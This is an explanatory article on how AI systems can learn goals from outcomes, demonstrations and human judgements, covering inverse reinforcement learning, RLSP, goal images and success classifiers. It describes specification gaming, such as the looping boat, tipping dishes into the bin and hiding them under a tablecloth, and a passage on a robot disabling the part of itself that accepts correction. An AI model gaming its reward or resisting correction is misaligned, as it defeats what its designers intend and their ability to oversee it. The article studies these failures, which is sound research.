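# Specifying an AI's goal by example: inferring what people want from outcomes, behaviour and judgements

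## What does it mean to specify a goal by example?

Specifying a goal by example means giving a machine evidence of what somebody wants and having it work out the goal. The evidence might be a finished piece of work, a recording of a person doing the job, or a person's judgement of which of two attempts came out better. Alternatively, a programmer can write the goal down as a formula or a list of rules. Researchers call learning a goal from evidence reward learning or, when the goals are broad human ones, value learning.

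The owner of a household robot might show it the dining table after dinner, cleared and wiped, as an example of what she wants. Another person would understand her well enough, but the robot could reproduce that sight in ways she would object to. The table looks the same whether the plates are clean in the cupboard or stacked dirty by the sink, and whether the leftovers are in the fridge or in the bin. The example also doesn't show whether she wants the table clear only tonight, because she needs it for work, or every night. Nor does it show what the robot should do with a half-finished jigsaw puzzle.

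Real robots have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. In January 2020 Quanta Magazine described a two-armed robot in Scott Niekum's laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin that watched a person put a fork to the left of a plate. The robot needed a few demonstrations to tell whether forks go to the left of plates or on that particular spot on the table.

### Why not just write the goal down?

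For some tasks, a simple rule for reward is enough. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a chess program needs only 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, has produced superhuman play from that rule. As an example of a task with no obvious rule, they use cleaning a table, which they take from Paul Christiano and colleagues (2017).

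Suppose the programmer tries anyway, and takes off one point for every object left on the table. A robot that sweeps everything onto the floor with one arm gets a perfect score faster than one that carries plates. So she adds a penalty for broken crockery, and now the quickest way to a perfect score is to tip everything into the bin. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, explains why this kind of patching tends to fail. Each patch blocks one route to a high score, and the system, still maximising its score, moves to the nearest route that remains open. He quotes a more general version of the argument from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. If an objective depends on only some of the variables in a situation, optimising it will often push the others to extreme values. The system loses no points by sacrificing something unscored and may gain a few, so the damage tends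 to fall on whatever the written goal leaves out.

This has happened in practice. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers, Rudner and Toner (2021) cite a case OpenAI reported in 2016, in which a system playing a boat-racing video game was rewarded for earning points. It learned to steer its boat in endless loops around a harbour, repeatedly setting it on fire, without finishing the race. Rudner and Toner separate the ideal specification (what the designer wants) from the design specification (what she writes) and the revealed specification (what the system actually does). In this case, these were roughly to win the race, to earn points and to circle in a burning boat.

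Longer lists help less than one might hope. Dorsa Sadigh, who works on human-robot interaction at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that anyone asked what a self-driving car should do will answer "collision avoidance". A car that gave this too much weight would crawl and brake until its passengers felt sick, and she has sat in San Francisco traffic behind one that had stalled for something like a plastic bag. Even a complete list would need a weight for each item. Abbeel and Ng used driving as their example in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* because an expert can show how she trades speed against comfort and safety but would struggle to write the weights down.

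People know a good deal about what they want that they can act on but can't put into words, and learning from examples is an attempt to get at that knowledge. Soares compares it to recognising cats in video. Writing a formal criterion for a cat is more or less hopeless, but nobody needs one, because a recogniser can learn from pictures of cats. The comparison is limited, since a wrong cat label does little harm, while Soares warns that the same kind of mistake about values could be dangerous and hard to notice. Switching from written objectives to examples also introduces a new problem. A real scene leaves out much less than a written objective, which omits most things, but nothing in the scene marks which parts mattered.

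### States, policies and rewards

Most technical work on the subject describes a task as a Markov decision process, a standard model of making choices one after another. A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, such as four dirty plates on the table, half a lasagne in its dish and an empty sink at nine o'clock. An *action* is something the robot or the person can do in that state, such as carrying a plate to the sink. The world then moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance, such as whether a plate slips. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or a probability for each possible action. Following a policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions over time, and the situation at the end is the *outcome*.

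A *reward function* scores states or actions, and so expresses a goal in numbers. Usually it depends only on some *features*, the measured properties of a state that the designer allows it to use. Say there are three, each equal to 1 when true and 0 when false: the table is clear (c), the plates are washed (w), the leftovers are in the bin (b). One possible reward function is

r(s) = 2c + w − 4b

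On this scoring, a clear table is worth 2, clean plates add 1, and throwing the food away loses 4. The weights specify the goal, but only in terms of what the features describe. No feature here describes the jigsaw, so no choice of weights will protect it.

The *discounted return* of a trajectory is its total reward, with later rewards counting for less:

R = r(s₀) + γ·r(s₁) + γ²·r(s₂) + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Set it to 0.9 and compare two short evenings. Both begin with a covered table, which scores 0. On the first evening the owner stacks the plates by the sink and leaves them there, so the scores run 0, 2, 2 and the return is 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.42. On the second she stacks them and then washes them, so the scores run 0, 2, 3 and the return is 1.8 + 2.43 = 4.23. Under this reward function washing wins by 0.81.

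Specifying a goal by example means inferring the reward function behind something a person did, made or said. This reverses the order in reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and searches for a policy with a high return.

### How choices reveal rewards

Inferring people's goals from their choices requires an assumption about how goals produce choices. The simplest is that people always choose the best option, but this is much too brittle. If the owner once leaves the plates by the sink because she's tired, the robot must rule out every reward function that gives washing them a higher score.

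Most methods assume something softer, that people choose better options more often. The usual form is the *Boltzmann-rational* rule. The probability of choosing option x is

P(x) = exp(β·R(x)) / Σ exp(β·R(y))

where the sum runs over all the options y and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. With β = 1, washing gets exp(4.23) ≈ 68.7 and stacking gets exp(3.42) ≈ 30.6, so she washes with probability 68.7 / 99.3, or about 69%. At β = 0 she might as well toss a coin. At β = 5 she washes 98% of the time, and as β grows without limit the rule turns back into perfect choice. Only the gap between the returns matters, so adding 100 to both changes nothing.

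The rule is useful because it can also be used in reverse, to infer the owner's goal from her behaviour. Suppose the robot starts out undecided between two hypotheses. Either the owner likes clean plates, as in the formula above, or she dislikes the noise of washing up at night, so that w counts −1 instead of +1. Under the second hypothesis, the return from washing drops to 2.61, and the chance that she washes is 31%. If she does wash, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to 69%, and a second evening of washing raises it to 83%. A third evening on which she only stacks lowers it back to 69% but doesn't refute it.

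Several fields arrived at this formula separately, so it has many names. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists "multinomial logit" among them, and "Bradley-Terry model" for choices between two options. Boltzmann's name comes from statistical physics, where an equation of the same form gives the probability that a system is in a state of a given energy (*Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014)*, 2014).

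Researchers agree less about what the randomness represents. In the economists' version, which Rawat and Rust derive, the person chooses perfectly every time, but partly for reasons the observer can't see, such as a headache. If the hidden part of each option's value follows a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), this gives exactly the same formula. Other work, including Ramachandran and Amir's in 2007, treats the randomness as error. A robot may need to act differently under the two interpretations, even when they share a formula. If the owner had a good hidden reason to leave the plates, the robot should leave them too in the same circumstances, but if she left them by mistake, it should wash them.

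The rule has known faults, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that inferring people's values accurately will take richer models of how they fall short of perfect choice. One property the paper names is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the ratio between two options' probabilities never depends on what else is available. If we put a second sponge by the sink, and count washing with the yellow sponge and washing with the green one as separate options, the probability that the owner only stacks the plates falls from 31% to 18%, even though a spare sponge doesn't make anyone keener to wash up. The rule is a convenient approximation, and its results depend on how the modeller lists the options.

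### Outcomes, behaviour and judgements

The robot could have three kinds of evidence. It could see only the cleared table, which is an outcome. It could watch the owner clear the table, which is behaviour. Or it could make two attempts of its own and ask her which she prefers, which gives it a judgement. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that one formula can cover all three, because each amounts to a choice from a set of options, even when nobody laid the options out.

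With a judgement, the options are explicit, since they are the two attempts being compared. With behaviour, they are all the trajectories the person could have followed, and with an outcome, they are all the states she could have left the room in. For outcomes, Jeon and colleagues give the example of a row of shoes by the front door. Somebody had to line the shoes up, so the row is evidence that they cared enough to do it. Many different evenings could leave the table in the same state, so outcomes need one more step, and in Jeon and colleagues' formula the robot averages over all the histories that would have led there.

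The kinds of evidence also differ in how much they narrow down the possible reward functions. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which a robot has to cross a room with a rug. The unknown reward function has three weights, for going on the rug, getting it dirty and reaching the goal. If a person prefers a path around the rug to a path over it, her answer rules out the half of the possible reward functions on which walking on the rug is good. It doesn't help determine the weight on reaching the goal, because both paths reach it. A demonstration of the path around the rug rules out more, because the person could also have grazed the rug or stopped short of the goal, and she did neither.

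To use that extra information, the robot has to guess what options the person had, and a wrong guess leads to a wrong inference. If the dishwasher was broken, a stack of plates by the sink shows very little about what the owner likes. Demonstrations are also limited to what people can do, while judgements can cover things they can't do themselves, such as a backflip.

### Inferring a goal and adopting it

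Inferring what someone wants is separate from acting on it. Economists often infer people's goals without adopting them. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which Gillingham and colleagues estimated the preferences of Danish car owners, who face one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, from how they bought and traded cars. Gillingham's team then used those preferences to predict what the same people would do under other tax rates and to compare the policies. Ramachandran and Amir likewise distinguish cases where the only aim is to learn the reward from cases where a learner needs the reward to perform the task.

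Soares makes this point with an analogy to evolution. Humans understand that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to offspring, but they don't conclude that contraception is wrong. A machine could likewise understand its owner's wishes very well and have no tendency to carry them out, so its designers have to build in that tendency.

Designers also have to specify how the AI gets from the goal it infers to a goal of its own. A robot that watches a family eat, infers that they want dinner, and copies that goal exactly will try to get dinner for itself, but its owner needs a robot that tries to get dinner for her.

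### Where the idea came from

The inferring half is much older. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring consumers' preferences from their purchases, an approach called revealed preference. Engineers reached a similar problem through control theory, where inverse optimal control is the search for the objective that a given controller is optimising. Rawat and Rust trace it to Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work on simple linear systems. In the 1980s, econometricians extended the economists' version to choices that unfold over time.

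Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), a three-page extended abstract, brought the problem into machine learning. Two years later, he and Andrew Ng published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which gave three methods for extracting a reward function from observed behaviour. They had two uses in mind, one for each half of the distinction: finding out what a natural system such as an animal is optimising, and helping a machine acquire a skill from an expert. They sought the reward because they considered it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. They also met the difficulty in the dinner table example, which they called degeneracy. A large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour, and they could only suggest sensible ways of picking one.

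The proposal that a machine should get its *own* values this way came later, from people worried about very capable systems. Daniel Dewey described such an agent in 2011. *Value learners & wireheading* explains that the agent starts with a probability distribution over possible utility functions, each of which scores whole histories, and has rules for updating that distribution on everything it observes and does. To choose an action, it scores each possible future by the utility functions it would believe in if that future came about, and weights the score by how likely the action makes that future. The agent therefore infers values and adopts them in a single calculation, but the result depends on the updating rules, which somebody still has to write.

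Soares, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took up the problem in 2015 and noticed that a system that acts on a goal before it has finished learning will also use its current ratings to judge further lessons. If the household robot has so far learned only that bare tables are good, and can predict that its owner's next correction will lead it to leave some things on the table, then its best action by its current ratings may be to disable the part of itself that takes corrections.

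## What can be inferred from a finished outcome alone?

Suppose the household robot arrives while its owner is out. It has no recording of her and nobody to ask, and it can observe only a single state, her living room as she left it. A basket by the back door holds two apples, and a vase stands in the middle of the floor.

A human guest could make a fair guess at what their host cares about. *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction* (Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, 2022) suggests that people do this by reconstructing what an unseen person must have done to leave the evidence. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turned much the same idea into an algorithm.

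The state of a room can help fill the gaps that written goals leave. People rarely think to tell a robot waiter not to damage the wine cabinet, because the cabinet is already standing safely where they want it. But that same arrangement is evidence of what they forget to mention. People who have lived in a room for a while have arranged it to suit themselves, so a robot can use the room to infer what the instruction left out.

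### The vase that nobody broke

Suppose the owner tells the robot to go to a purple door, and the shortest route runs through the vase. The instruction doesn't tell the robot to avoid it. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) argues that the robot can still infer from the intact vase that she probably cares about it. If she had wanted it broken, she would have broken it, and if she didn't care, she would probably have knocked it over at some point. The robot can't infer her preference about the carpet this way, because the room would look the same whether or not she likes walking on it.

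Some made-up numbers show how strong this evidence is. Suppose an owner who cares about the vase gets past it safely 98% of the time, and an owner who doesn't care gets past it safely 50% of the time. The robot starts at even odds. If it knows that she has crossed the room once, the intact vase raises the probability that she cares to

0.98 / (0.98 + 0.5) ≈ 66%

An intact vase is evidence that she cares about it only to the extent that carelessness would have broken it. After five crossings, the vase has a 0.98⁵ ≈ 90% chance of being intact if she cares and a 0.5⁵ ≈ 3% chance if she doesn't, so a robot that started at 50% can be 97% sure that she cares. If the vase were in a corner where nobody walks, it would be certain to survive whether or not she cared, and the robot would stay at 50%.

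### Adding up the possible pasts

In the calculation above, the robot knew how often the owner had walked past. Usually it won't, and it has to consider every past that could have led to the room it sees. Shah and colleagues call their method Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, or RLSP. It gives each possible goal a score:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(s₋ₙ) · Π π(aₜ | sₜ, θ) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here s₀ is the observed state and θ is the list of weights in the reward function, such as the 2, 1 and −4 for the dinner table. The sum runs over every trajectory of n steps that ends in s₀, and the product over the steps in each trajectory. For each trajectory, p(s₋ₙ) is the probability of its starting state, π is the probability that a person with goal θ would choose each action, and P is the probability that each action would lead to the state that followed. π follows the Boltzmann-rational rule, in a form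 that Shah and colleagues take from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The algorithm then picks the θ that makes s₀ most likely, with some allowance for how plausible the weights were beforehand.

For example, suppose the owner came in from either the hall or the kitchen, which the robot thinks equally likely, and her route passes the vase only if she came from the hall. Summing over both routes, the probability of finding the vase intact is 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.99 if she cares, and 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 if she doesn't. The robot ends up 57% sure that she cares, between the 66% it would reach if it knew she came from the hall and the 50% if it knew she came from the kitchen.

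The algorithm starts from a guess at the best weights and improves it in steps. For each past that fits the observed state, it works out which change to the weights would make that past more likely. It then averages these changes, counting a past more heavily if it is more probable under the current guess. In a small enough world, a computer can do this exactly.

### Five small rooms

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in gridworlds, simple worlds made of squares. In each one, the robot's instruction left out something the owner wanted. RLSP inferred the owner's reward from the state of the room, and the robot then maximised a weighted sum of the inferred reward and the instruction.

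They compared it with three simpler approaches. The first robot only followed the instruction. The second also lost points for any change to the measured features of the room. The third used relative reachability, a 2018 proposal by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues that deducts points when the robot's actions make states unreachable that would have stayed reachable if it had done nothing.

| Room | Instruction alone | Penalty for change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
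|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | fails | works | works | works |
| Toy train | fails | fails | works | works |
| Apples | fails | fails | fails | works |
| Batteries, full instruction | works | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | works |
| Batteries, partial instruction | fails | fails | fails | works |
| Far-away vase | fails | works | works | fails |

In the toy train room, a train runs round a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot penalised for change broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. RLSP put no weight on the train's position, because the train moves regardless of what Alice wants, so a preference about its position doesn't help to explain the state of the room.

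In the apple room, the robot was given no instruction. It saw two apples in a basket that had started out empty, and only RLSP led it to pick more, because a penalty can only give a robot reasons to leave things alone.

In the battery room, the train stops if it runs for ten steps without a new battery, and one of the two spare batteries is gone. RLSP inferred that Alice wanted the train running, and the robot kept it supplied with batteries even when the instruction mentioned only the purple door. Both penalties counted using a battery as damage. RLSP also inferred that Alice disliked batteries, since the room would look almost the same whether she wanted to get rid of them or to power the train. This did no harm in the test, but a robot with that goal might throw out the spares.

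These rooms are a favourable setting. Shah and colleagues designed them to show what the method can and can't do, chose the features by hand, and told the robot exactly how each world works. They also tuned the balance between the instruction and the added reward or penalty, both for RLSP and for the methods they compared it with. The results are good evidence that a single state can contain this information, but much weaker evidence that a robot could extract it from a real living room.

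### Where she started and how long she had

RLSP failed to protect the far-away vase because the robot was given the corner where Alice had started. Her route from there went nowhere near the vase, so the robot gave broken vases a weight of about zero and went straight through it. When Shah and colleagues withheld her starting point and had the robot treat every starting state as equally likely, it avoided the vase. Some of Alice's possible pasts now began at the purple door, and her shortest route from there would have gone through the vase.

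The example with two doors shows the same pattern. Without information about where the owner came from, the robot is 57% confident. With that information, it would be 50% confident if she came from the kitchen and 66% if she came from the hall, so the missing information can raise or lower its confidence. Likewise, in the room with the vase in the way, RLSP penalised broken vases less when it wasn't given Alice's starting position.

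Shah and colleagues say that uncertainty about the start stops the algorithm from overfitting to the few trajectories that fit a known one. That description is fair, but the result with the far-away vase still seems to me partly luck.

Alice never took the walks that saved the vase, and she would have left the room in the same state if she hadn't cared about the vase. So the robot became more careful without learning anything more about her. A more direct way to make it cautious would be to have it keep track of every plausible reward function and avoid damage wherever they disagree. Shah and colleagues wrote a version of RLSP that samples from the whole range of reward functions, but it was slower and noisier, and they didn't test it further.

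The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes only one or two steps, almost any goal could explain them. If it assumes too many steps, the effect depends on the kind of preference. A vase that has survived 100 steps is better evidence of care than one that has survived ten, but two apples picked in 100 steps suggest that Alice isn't very interested in apples. In the battery room, a history of 100 steps only made sense if she had waited until the 98th step to put the battery in, and hardly any goal would explain that wait. When the assumption was badly wrong, the robot did about as well as if it had followed the instruction alone.

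Inferring preferences from real plans is harder, because a robot may arrive in the middle of one. If the owner is halfway through baking and the robot treats the current state of the kitchen as a finished outcome, it will infer that she likes flour on the worktop.

### Simulating the past backwards

Adding up every possible past is only feasible in a tiny world. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced the full sum with a sample of likely pasts. Their method, Deep RLSP, works backwards from the observed state. One neural network predicts the action that came just before, another predicts the state in which the person took it, and repeating these two steps produces a whole trajectory.

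The algorithm then simulates forwards from the start of that trajectory, using a policy trained on its current estimate of the reward. It raises the weights of features that are more common in the backward runs and lowers the weights of features that are more common in the forward runs. Suppose the current estimate is that the owner wants the vase broken. The vase is intact in the backward runs, because it is intact in the observed state, but the simulated owner breaks it in the forward runs. The update therefore lowers the estimated reward for broken vases. The weights stop changing once the features are equally common in both sets of runs.

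Lindner and colleagues tried this on simulated bodies in the MuJoCo physics simulator. These included a pendulum to balance, a two-legged runner called the Cheetah and a one-legged Hopper. They trained an expert policy on the true reward, took 1, 10 or 50 states from its runs, and gave Deep RLSP only those states and the simulator. They also tried a much simpler method, AverageFeatures, which rewards the body for resembling the average of the observed states and ignores how those states came about. The table gives average scores on the true reward over three runs.

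| Task | Expert | Deep RLSP: 1 / 10 / 50 states | AverageFeatures: 1 / 10 / 50 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1,000 | 303 / 335 / 339 | 6 / 3 / 6 |
| Cheetah, forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 / 6,917 / 6,078 | 6,466 / 6,245 / 4,504 |
| Cheetah, backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 / 7,917 / 7,588 | 12,443 / 12,829 / 11,616 |
| Hopper, falls penalised | 3,363 | 1,850 / 2,998 / 1,667 | 2,537 / 3,103 / 2,078 |

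The simple method won easily on running backwards, where it came within 13% of the expert. On running forwards it led only when given a single state, and the runs varied too much for that lead to mean much. Lindner and colleagues conclude that one state specifies running very well. That makes sense because a state in MuJoCo includes the speed of every joint, so a snapshot of a running Cheetah shows its direction.

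On the pendulum, AverageFeatures failed completely. Deep RLSP did better on average, but its standard error was almost as large as its score, which is what one good run and two failures would produce. It also had help from recordings of an expert balancing the pendulum, which Lindner and colleagues added to the training data because random movements never keep the pendulum up for long. GAIL, an established imitation method that was also given the expert's actions, scored a perfect 1,000 on the pendulum but below zero in five of its six Cheetah tests.

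Reconstructing the past helped more when the skill was less obvious. From one state of a Cheetah balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance and hop slowly forwards, though it sometimes fell over. AverageFeatures produced nothing similar. Jumping was harder to infer because a body in mid-air could be making many different movements. With one state the Cheetah hopped erratically, and with 50 it came fairly close to the original jump. Lindner and colleagues judged these skills by watching videos, after an automatic measure of similarity was inconclusive.

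For comparison, AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) reports that teaching the Cheetah to run forwards from human judgements took 750 comparisons. But Deep RLSP used much more than "a single state". It had a simulator and a thousand runs of random movement from which to learn how the body moves. The observed states also came from a policy that was already good at the task, which is usually not true of the state of a living room.

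The learned rewards were fragile too. When Lindner and colleagues heavily optimised new policies for the balancing and jumping rewards, these policies behaved much worse than those Deep RLSP had learned while inferring the rewards. The balancing Cheetah tended to fall over or do forward flips.

### What people made and what merely happened

Shah and Krasheninnikov use the effort an outcome requires to judge what it shows about people's preferences. An outcome that takes effort, such as apples collected in a basket, will come about under only a few of the possible reward functions, so seeing it is evidence for those few. An outcome that takes no effort, such as dust settling on a vase, will come about under most of them, so a dusty vase doesn't mean that the owner likes dust.

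To apply this, the robot has to know the dynamics, meaning how the world changes with and without people's help. A robot that thought vases stayed clean by themselves would conclude from a dusty vase that its owner had made an effort to get it dusty. The robot can't learn the dynamics from a single state. Lindner and colleagues found it quite hard to train good enough backward models, even for simulated bodies. Their models were reasonable over ten steps, but over longer stretches errors built up and the results got worse. When they replaced the simulator with a learned forward model, the resulting rewards and policies didn't carry over to the actual environment.

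RLSP infers a person's preferences only from what her own actions could have changed. Jeon and colleagues changed it slightly to fit their general formula, which treats the observed state as the person's choice from all possible states. In their version, an intact vase in a far corner counts as something the owner chose over a broken one, even if she has never been near it.

RLSP misses things that people value but didn't create. For example, people want oxygen in the atmosphere, but they didn't work to put it there, so RLSP wouldn't infer that they care about it. Shah and colleagues, who give this example, consider the problem minor for household robots but potentially important for more capable systems. A system that runs factories could affect the atmosphere far more than a robot vacuum is likely to.

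### Goals that one state can't settle

Even if an AI has a perfect model of how its environment works, the goal of being in exactly the observed state will always fit the evidence well. Lindner and colleagues warn that a neural network free to learn any reward from one state would probably learn something close to this, giving a reward of 1 to the observed state and 0 to every other state. A robot with that goal would get no reward if a single cushion had been moved.

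Suppose a thousand arrangements of the living room are equally tidy. An owner who simply likes tidiness would leave the room in this particular arrangement about one time in a thousand, while an owner who wanted exactly this arrangement would leave it that way nearly every time. The observed state is therefore about a thousand times more likely under the second goal, and only the robot's prior beliefs can counter this. If the robot assigns half its prior probability to tidiness and spreads the other half evenly over the thousand exact arrangements, each exact arrangement starts out a thousand times less probable than tidiness. The two factors cancel, so after seeing the room the robot considers tidiness and this exact arrangement about equally likely.

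RLSP mostly avoids the problem because its rewards depend on only a few features, which are unlikely to include the position of a cushion. Deep RLSP first learns its features by training a network to compress and reconstruct states, then infers the goal.

Outcomes are also harder to interpret in shared homes. If one flatmate likes the window open and the other likes it shut, they may leave it half open, and a robot that assumes a single owner will infer that somebody likes half-open windows. Lindner and colleagues expect such cases to need new algorithms, because each person constrains what the others can do.

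A single owner can also be unable to get what he wants. Lindner and colleagues imagine Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. A robot that sees only the room may infer that he doesn't mind the mess, since he could have tidied up and didn't. If he then asks it to clean, the inferred reward will conflict with his request. Shah, in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World* (2020), calls this a "status quo bias". RLSP assumes that people have already shaped the state to their liking, so the reward it infers tends to favour leaving everything as it is.

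For this reason Shah recommends the method mainly for learning what a robot shouldn't change, and treats the result as a starting belief for the robot to revise as it interacts with the person. Shah and colleagues also suggest splitting the inferred reward into the task Alice was doing, such as walking to the black door, and standing conditions, such as keeping vases intact. The robot would then keep only the standing conditions and take its task from the instruction. Evidence from more people could help separate the two parts, because their tasks differ but most of them want their vases intact.

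It is unclear whether anyone has taken the single-state problem much further since 2021. Researchers still study such unspoken preferences, but *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), for example, uses more evidence than a single state. Its household agent gets an instruction such as "Prepare an apple" along with several recordings of past behaviour, and has to work out which of the recorded habits is relevant to the apple.

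## Can a machine be trained on examples of success?

A robot that infers preferences from the state of a room has to guess why the room looks as it does, because nobody arranged it to teach the robot. Its owner could instead clear the table, photograph it, and tell the robot to make the table look like that. She doesn't have to show the robot how. In *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021) point out that a person can use both arms to make examples for a one-armed robot, or find examples on the internet.

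### Getting closer to a picture

The simplest version uses one photograph, the *goal image*. The robot compares it with what its camera sees and gets more reward the more closely the two match. Comparing them pixel by pixel works badly, because switching on a lamp changes almost every pixel while a dirty fork left on the table changes only a few. So researchers train a network to measure a more useful distance.

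Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans*, measured distance in time. They took about 220,000 short videos of people handling objects, picked pairs of frames from the same video, and trained a network to predict how many frames lay between them. For a camera image s and a goal image g, the output d(s, g) estimates how long a competent person would need to get from one to the other. The reward for reaching s is

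r = −[d(s, g) − d(g, g)] / T

where T is a scaling constant and a negative bracket counts as zero. The term d(g, g) corrects for videos in which the person finished early and sat idle, which teach the network that even the goal is a few frames away from itself. If d(g, g) is 2, a cluttered table at distance 42 scores −40/T and a half-cleared one at distance 22 scores −20/T.

Time also reflects how some changes are easier to make than to undo. A cup falls off a table in a moment but takes much longer to put back.

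On five simulated tasks, the learned distance sped up training by up to 18 times. In the main comparison, the simulator also gave the robot a point for finishing, so the picture served mainly to guide it towards the goal. On some tasks, though, the distance was enough by itself.

Some current planners still use goal images. They predict the results of many action sequences and choose the one that should end closest to the image. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (Barbeau, Roy and colleagues, 2026) notes that a goal image gives precise guidance near the goal but little when the goal lies further ahead than the planner can reliably predict. Goal images are also impractical to obtain for complex tasks, since somebody has to produce the result before the robot can. The paper's own planner turns a written instruction into a series of intermediate targets, and it did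 better than planners that used goal images. However, it needed recordings of whole tasks, as well as pictures of how they ended, to learn those targets.

### What a picture fixes and what it leaves out

Like the exact state of a living room, a photograph specifies too much, down to the evening light and the position of every cup on the shelf behind the table.

A picture of the goal also specifies too little, as with the cleared dinner table, because it leaves out whatever the camera couldn't see and how the result was reached. If the robot smashes a plate and hides the pieces, the table still matches the picture. Alakuijala and colleagues assume that each image captures the full state of the environment, which is reasonable for a simulated tabletop but not for a kitchen with closed cupboards.

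Using several pictures helps with the excess detail. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) gave a robot arm pictures of a book in different empty slots on a shelf. The arm usually learned to use the nearest slot, whereas a single goal image would have sent it to the same slot every time.

The picture can even come from outside the task's setting. In *Cross-Domain Perceptual Reward Functions*, Edwards, Sood and Isbell (2017) used a hand sign to tell a program which coloured room to find in a maze, and sheet music to tell it which tune to play. Their network matched new situations to the right goal 98% of the time for hand signs and 89% for sheet music. A hand sign carries no information about the lighting in the room, but the network first needed many matched pairs of signs and rooms, and those pairs determined which details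 count.

Adding more photographs doesn't supply information that photographs leave out. For example, eighty photographs of a clear table show no more about how it was cleared than one does.

### Learning to recognise success

With enough pictures, a designer can train a *success classifier*, a network that estimates the probability that a state counts as the task being done. The reward is usually the logarithm of that probability:

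r(s) = log p(success | s)

A state that the classifier rates at 1% scores −4.6, one at 50% scores −0.7, and one at 99% scores about −0.01. The robot therefore gets a higher score for partial progress, provided the probability rises gradually as the robot gets closer to the goal.

A classifier also needs examples of failure, and the method tends to break down when those examples are incomplete. Suppose the owner supplies photographs of a clear table and of a table covered in dishes, and the robot then throws a white tablecloth over the dishes. The classifier's training included no example like this, and a smooth white surface may look more like the clear table than the cluttered one. If it does, the robot can get the reward by covering the dishes, which is easier than washing them.

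Such mistakes matter even when they are rare. If a classifier wrongly accepts only one unfamiliar state in 1,000, a robot that tries 25,000 of them will find about 25 of these errors, and reinforcement learning will train it to return to whichever is easiest to reach. Singh and colleagues say that preventing this would require examples of failure covering the whole range of possible states, but nobody can photograph every way a table can be left uncleared. Other kinds of learned reward can be exploited in the same way.

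Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) proposed a remedy in *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (VICE), which takes its examples of failure from the robot's own behaviour. After the robot has acted for a while, the method adds the states the robot reached to the training set as failures and retrains the classifier. The robot then learns from the updated reward. Once the robot starts using the tablecloth, pictures of the tablecloth become examples of failure.

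When the robot succeeds, those states are also labelled as failures. Real success still scores higher than the tablecloth, because it appears in the success pictures too. Suppose each round of training uses 100 success pictures, all showing a clear table, and 100 of the robot's states. If 25 of the robot's states show a clear table, an ideal classifier gives a clear table a score of 100/125, or 80%. If all 100 do, it gives 50%. The tablecloth appears only among the failures, so it gets 0%.

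VICE also corrects for how often the robot does something. Its classifier has the form

D(s, a) = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

where f is the learned score that serves as the reward and π is the probability that the current policy takes action a. When the robot takes an action often, a large π already accounts for the action turning up among the failures, so training doesn't have to push f down as well. Fu and colleagues also let the designer choose whether the event should happen once or hold at every step, which a photograph of a clear table can't settle.

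This approach needs a great many examples of success. With only a few, the classifier can memorise them and reject everything else, including a cleared table in slightly different light. Singh and colleagues report that VICE sometimes needed several thousand examples, or around 50,000 if they were images, as well as millions of steps of practice.

### Three tasks on a real robot

Singh and colleagues reduced both burdens by letting the robot reuse old experience and ask questions. At regular intervals, it showed the user one image and asked whether the task was done. From the images collected since the last question, it chose the one that the classifier rated most likely to show success. This worked better than the standard practice of asking about the image the classifier is least sure of. The robot is trained to reach states that the classifier scores highly, so the mistakes that matter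 are failures with high scores.

They tested this on a real robot arm whose only input was camera images. It had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box, and put a book into an empty slot on a shelf. For each task, the user supplied 80 pictures of success. The percentages below are success rates over ten trials of the trained policy.

| Task | Robot time | Questions, where used | Both remedies | Questions only | Robot's states as failures only | Fixed classifier |
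|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 90 minutes | 25 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Cloth | 4 hours | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Book | 3 hours | 75 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The fixed classifier failed on all three tasks, and only the combined method worked on all of them. The combined method already labels the robot's states as failures, so a "no" from the user adds nothing, and Singh and colleagues discarded it. A "yes" adds a new image of success, so the questions mainly recover real successes that the automatic labelling had marked as failures.

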